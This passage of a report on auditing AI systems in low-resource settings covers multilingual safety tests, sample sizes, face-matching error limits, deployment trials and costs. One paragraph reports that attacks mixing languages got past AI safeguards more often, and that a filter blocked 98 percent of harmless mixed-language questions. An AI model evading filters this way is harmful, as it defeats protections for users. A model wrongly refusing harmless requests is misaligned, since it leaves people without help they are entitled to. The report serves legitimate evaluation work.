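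A hate speech detection contest that Mustafa and Wu discuss suggests that labels can matter this much. The best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India with little digital text, and 0.81 in English. The organisers attributed the Bodo result partly to the quality of its dataset. Agreement among the Bodo annotators was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 among the English annotators.

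Adapting an existing test also takes a lot of work. Dias lists what Tomar and colleagues had to do to turn the American bias test BBQ into one for India:

1. check the question templates by hand, and remove, change or add templates where necessary;
2. have people confirm that the templates made sense in India;
3. translate them into seven Indian languages;
4. have human translators check the machine translations;
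5. develop new ways of scoring the answers.

They could run their first experiment only after that. In the categories that the two tests share, most of the American templates were kept unchanged, but someone had to read all of them to find that out.

Mustafa and Wu end their review of multilingual safety tests with six principles for designing better ones:

1. Include a minimum amount of material by native speakers, and say how much of the rest is translated or machine-written.
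2. Report results for every language as a matter of course.
3. Take the categories of harm from local communities, or check them with those communities.
4. Measure how often the system blocks harmless content as well as how often it misses harm.
5. Treat dialects and the mixing of languages as central conditions of the test.
6. Test under realistic conditions, in which harmful content is rare and some users try to evade the filters.

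Evidence for the fifth principle comes from a study in which attacks that mixed languages within a sentence succeeded 46.7 percent more often than attacks in English alone. A filter in the same study blocked 98 percent of harmless questions that mixed languages. A test in standard Swahili could therefore miss both successful attacks and wrongly blocked questions among young Kenyans who mix Swahili with English.

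The principles are sensible but incomplete. Mustafa and Wu don't say how much native material is enough, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that better test design makes deployed systems safer. The sixth principle may be the hardest to follow. Only one of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed had been used in a live commercial setting, and those built with the most local knowledge tended to be the furthest from deployment.

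### How many items and people a test needs

The auditors should report misses and false alarms separately for each group, which requires enough examples of each. The usual formula for the number of items per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two groups. The figure 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5 percent, so the test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference if the groups don't differ. The figure 0.84 sets the *power* at 80 percent, so the test has an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it is real. With miss rates of 5 and 10 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

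| Error rate in one group | Error rate in the other | Items needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

To measure a miss rate, all 430 items per group must be messages that really are urgent. If one message in 50 is urgent, staff must read about 21,500 messages per group to find them. With five groups and half a minute per message, that is about 900 hours of reading. Hate speech is even rarer, and at the 0.2 percent rate found on Kenyan Twitter, staff would have to read about 215,000 tweets per group.

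Auditors can save time by reading most of the messages that look suspicious and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full collection. If they read only the messages the software flagged, they would never see the harmful ones it missed. False alarms are easier to measure because most messages are harmless.

Comparing more groups also increases the risk of false findings. Five groups make ten pairwise comparisons. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false finding, auditors will report an average of one false difference in every two audits of a system that treats all groups equally. They should therefore name the most important comparisons in advance.

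Face recognition needs a different calculation, because false matches are so rare that a test may find none. If the false match rate is p, the chance of no false match in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

To show with 95 percent confidence that the false match rate for each group is below 0.00003, an auditor needs about 100,000 comparisons per group without a false match.

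A good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.00001, a third of the allowed rate, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one false match in 100,000 comparisons. A larger test is fairer to the vendor. With 500,000 comparisons, the auditor can allow up to eight false matches and still be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.00003. The same system would then pass about 93 percent of the time.

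The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and repeated photographs of the same people break that assumption. Suppose an auditor takes ten photographs each of 50 people and compares every photograph with those of everyone else. That makes 122,500 comparisons, which would be enough if they were independent, but they cover only 1,225 different pairs of people. If two people look alike in one pair of photographs, they will probably look alike in the others. In the worst case, the extra photographs add no information and the upper limit is 3 ÷ 1,225, or about 0.0024, which is 80 times the target.

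Reusing people across pairs can make a test misleading, even with only one photograph of each person. Comparing 448 people with one another gives just over 100,000 pairs. Suppose one person in 500 has a face that the software falsely matches to 1 percent of strangers, and the software makes no other false matches. The overall false match rate is then about 0.00004, so the system should fail. A test of 100,000 pairs would wrongly pass it about 2 percent of the time if each person appeared in only one pair, but about 41 percent of the time if the pairs came from 448 people. This is mainly because the smaller group may include nobody with such a face. Auditors should therefore report how many people took part and base the margin of error on that number.

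Using each person only once would require 200,000 people per group, which few cities could manage. For a system that searches a watchlist, testing whole searches is easier. If 300 volunteers from one group, none of them on the list, walk past the city's own cameras without setting off an alarm, the false alarm rate for that group is below about 1 percent. This result holds only while the threshold and watchlist stay much the same, but it describes the risk that people on the street face.

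### Testing the system in use

A system can handle every test message well and still fail the women who depend on it. Brian Gillo, a researcher writing for the Global Center on AI Governance, proposes a *deployment benchmark*, which tests whether a system works reliably in the conditions where people will use it. His example is credit scoring at a rural savings cooperative in Kenya. The software rates a farmer as high risk because his family holds its land without a formal title, and a loan officer who knows his repayment history overrules the rating.

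A deployment benchmark would test how the software performs when a borrower's payments are spread over several mobile money services, when the connection drops, and when the person reading the score is a loan officer instead of a data scientist. It would also measure how often staff overrule the software and whether it improves their decisions. Gillo wants governments to demand evidence from comparable places before they buy. The farmer in his example is hypothetical, and he doesn't report a trial of the method.

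In *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts*, Pant, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail how to run such a test. They work for Wadhwani AI, which builds health and farming tools in India. They want testers to report separately on each technical part, on whether users complete the whole task, and on how much performance drops in difficult conditions. For a voice system, those conditions include background noise, cheap microphones, mixed languages and lost data. For a chatbot, they include slow connections and out-of-date information.

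The maternity service shows why the whole task needs its own score. Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of urgent messages everywhere. In town, 99 percent of messages arrive promptly and nurses act on 95 percent of alerts in time. In the villages, the figures are 90 and 80 percent.

Town: 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 89 percent of urgent cases get help in time

Villages: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68 percent

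A test of the software would find no difference between the two groups of women. The service could find the difference by running the software for a few weeks alongside its existing helpline, so that a missed message would still reach a nurse.

Datta, a radiologist, describes what can happen without such a trial in *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*. A hospital team in Delhi built software that read chest X-rays with 95 percent accuracy, then installed it at a rural health centre with an older X-ray machine and no radiologist. Nobody there could tell which reports were wrong. When the research team checked them, the results were so bad that the team shut the project down. Datta gives no names or error rates and calls the story "not a completely hypothetical scenario", so it's better as an illustration than as evidence.

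### Publishing the results and acting on them

Pant and colleagues propose a one-page card for officials who won't read a technical report. It lists the exact version tested, the intended use, the results in good and bad conditions, the worst result for any group or site, and what happens when the system fails. It also records whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a pilot or several sites.

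An audit also needs a rule for stopping the system. Pant and colleagues ask developers to publish their "deactivation triggers", the conditions under which someone will switch the system off. The health service might decide to suspend the software if it misses more than 10 percent of urgent messages in any language, and name the official who will do it. The contract should let the service stop paying at that point, because the official may otherwise hesitate to switch off something the county is still paying for.

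Part of the audit will have to be repeated when the vendor changes the model or the patients change. Between audits, nurses can recheck a random sample of messages each month, including some that the software marked harmless.

### Cost and other obstacles

Dias interviewed 20 people who test AI systems in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and many said a lack of computing power was a major obstacle. Running HELM, a large American set of tests, on 30 models cost $38,001 in fees to model providers and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. Renting processors from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their power. About three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips is in the United States.

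These figures matter more for broad research than for an audit of one product. HELM sent about 17 million queries to its models. The maternity audit might need 430 urgent and 430 ordinary messages in each of five groups, or 4,300 in all. Gaikwad's small test of an open model in five languages took about two hours on one computer. The health service's larger expense would probably be the 900 hours of reading, which would cost $17,000 to $48,000 at the rates one multilingual project paid its translators. Kenyan nurses might charge less, but reading messages would take them away from patients.

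Skilled people are also scarce. An audit may need programmers, statisticians, social scientists and lawyers, and many who train in poorer countries leave for better-paid jobs. Public money is limited too. Dias compares initial AI trust and safety budgets of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with 2025 budgets of $82 million for the American safety institute and $65 million for the British one.

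Closed models are harder to audit because testers depend on the vendor for access and may have to pay for every query. African participants at a February 2026 roundtable asked for access to models for evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*. A government about to buy a product can demand access more easily than a university can.

Data protection law can obstruct even an audit meant to protect people. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, used *federated learning*, which keeps data on local devices, and blockchain cryptography to test AI safety legally. Both are costly and hard to set up. Dias argues that removing names and other identifying details could protect people equally well for much less money. That may be true of some loan records, but not of photographs, since a face identifies a person without a name. American law can also prevent companies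 from giving users' messages, even anonymised ones, to a foreign government unless its country has a suitable agreement with the United States.

Governments may also fear trade retaliation if they demand tests from American companies, as happened to the European Union. Few businesses audit voluntarily. One interviewee said that companies in the Global South mostly do so when they have foreign clients and need to satisfy rules such as the EU's AI Act. The interviewees do this kind of work for a living, so they have a reason to want more of it, but the laws and prices they describe are easy to check.

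Dias suggests that when money is short, an audit should start with the most critical uses, such as health and finance, and with checks on an organisation's procedures, which are cheaper than testing its products. The first suggestion is better. Procedural checks failed to reveal the industrial silicone in PIP's breast implants, and they wouldn't reveal that a chatbot misunderstands Luo.

### Who is building the capacity

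Sibande spoke at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. The network's founders are India's Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps. They announced five projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government buyers, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI for health workers. The guidelines for buyers could be the most useful to a county health service, which has to know what to ask for before it can refuse a bad offer.

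In May the network announced a report on AI safety in the Global South, due before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027 (Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026)). The network plans to study how people use AI systems and where existing safety frameworks fall short.

African institutions have taken several other first steps. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator has a scheme for supervising new AI applications. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched a research hub in September 2025 (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). In October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa opened a centre that plans to test AI systems on African languages and conditions. Its laboratory is still a proposal, and it can't certify anything until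 it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation (allAfrica, *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, 2026).

Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could build such institutions and proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a similar plan, with tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum of governments. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed in September 2026 that the BRICS countries set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI.

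Most of these efforts are too new to judge, and they may compete for the same few experts. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, warned at the launch that several networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. A regional institute would be far from the clinics and police stations where many failures occur, so it would need local partners.

### Objections to local audits

*Repeating tests in every country wastes money.* If every African health ministry separately tested the same chatbot in Swahili, most of them would learn little. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked at the launch how careful testing with local communities could extend to thousands of languages and still be affordable. The best answer is to pool tests and match the size of each audit to the possible harm. A tool that drafts office emails may need only a quick check, while a low-risk change to a well-tested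 medical tool may need only the equivalent of a drug regulator's bridging study. Some buyers won't be able to afford even that, and they might be better off with a small pilot or a simpler system whose errors staff can see.

*Auditors have to collect dangerous information.* To compare error rates for Dalits and Brahmins, they must know who belongs to which group, and a list of Dalits or of gay people could help someone persecute them. But an audit needs only a few hundred volunteers per group, and an outside body can hold their details, publish only totals and delete the records afterwards. Even this may be too risky where exposure could lead to prison or violence. Auditors can then use invented cases, as BBQ does, but they won't learn how the system treats real members of the group.

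*Local authorities may control the result.* A police force that audits its own cameras has an interest in passing them. Dias says that governments can play a vital role in evaluating some systems because they are independent, but in policing and welfare the government is usually the deployer. The auditors should answer to someone else, such as a court, an ombudsman or a university, and publish enough for others to repeat the work. A regional institute could recheck a sample. These safeguards won't help much where judges and academics also fear the government. There, a foreign test may be more trustworthy than a local one, even though it covers local conditions less well.

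*An audit can make an unacceptable system look respectable.* If a city shows that its street cameras make equally few errors for everyone, opponents of mass surveillance may find it harder to object, even though their objection wasn't about error rates. The card that Pant and colleagues designed illustrates this danger because none of its four possible recommendations ("not ready", "pilot only", "constrained rollout" and "scale candidate") rules out eventual deployment.

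An audit should come after a decision on whether the use is acceptable at all, and people with no stake in the sale should take part in that decision. The audit report should then say that it assumed the use was acceptable. Some campaigners would still refuse to cooperate, and they may be right if the system should not exist. But when a system is already running, refusing to test it can leave the people it harms without evidence. Opponents of the British police's face searches have a stronger case because the government's own test measured the bias.

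### What countries can share

Some parts of an audit can move between countries more easily than others.

| Part of the audit | Can another country reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Testing software, consent forms and contract clauses | Yes, after changes for local law |
| The vendor's results for a named version | Yes, if the version and settings are the same |
| Face matching error rates | As a first check, for people from the same region |
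| List of groups and harms | As a starting point for local people to correct |
| Test items and labels in a shared language | If local speakers agree with them |
| Tests of cameras, phones and connections | Only where these are the same |
| Tests of the watchlist, the staff and the appeals process | No |

Much of the software is already free, including Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute and Project Moonshot from Singapore. Governments have also tried sharing the work of testing. In 2025, agencies from the European Union and eight countries, including Kenya, Singapore and Britain, tested models together in ten languages for five kinds of harm. Dias reports that they concluded safeguards were weaker outside English and automatic translation of test material was not good enough.

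A Tanzanian health service could use the Kenyan maternity messages in a similar way. Its nurses could label a random sample of a few hundred without seeing the Kenyan labels. If they agree with the Kenyan nurses about as often as the Kenyan nurses agreed with one another, the rest of the Swahili messages are probably usable. The service would still have to add expressions that only Tanzanians use, and test the software with its own nurses and phone networks.
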